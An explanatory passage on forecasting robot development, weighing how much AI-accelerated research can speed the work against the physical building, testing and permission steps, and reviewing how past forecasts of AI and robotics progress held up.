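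The main objection is that robotics research is partly physical. Someone has to build the hand, wear it out, find the broken tendon and build another. Suppose robots would need 15 more years at the present pace, and physical work takes up half of that time. If AI made all the thinking and programming ten times faster, the job would still take 8.25 years (7.5 + 7.5/10), and no further speedup of that kind could bring it below 7.5. If physical work takes up only a fifth of the time, the total falls to 4.2 years (3 + 12/10). Much of the disagreement about robots is about the size of that share, which nobody has measured.

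Forecasters who expect fast progress can answer that the time needed for physical testing is not fixed. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 actions, its makers need about 30,000 actions without a failure. At one action a minute, that takes one robot about three weeks, or 100 robots five hours. More money and more robots can therefore shorten this testing a lot. They help less with showing that a joint lasts five years, or with getting permission to enter thousands of strangers' homes.

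Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts for the first step, automated research. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Successful forecasters of world events and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

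Those results do not necessarily apply to robots. Moravec's dates for household robots were much too early, and so was the 2016 survey's date for laundry. But more recently, robots completed most of Holson's household challenges sooner than he had expected.
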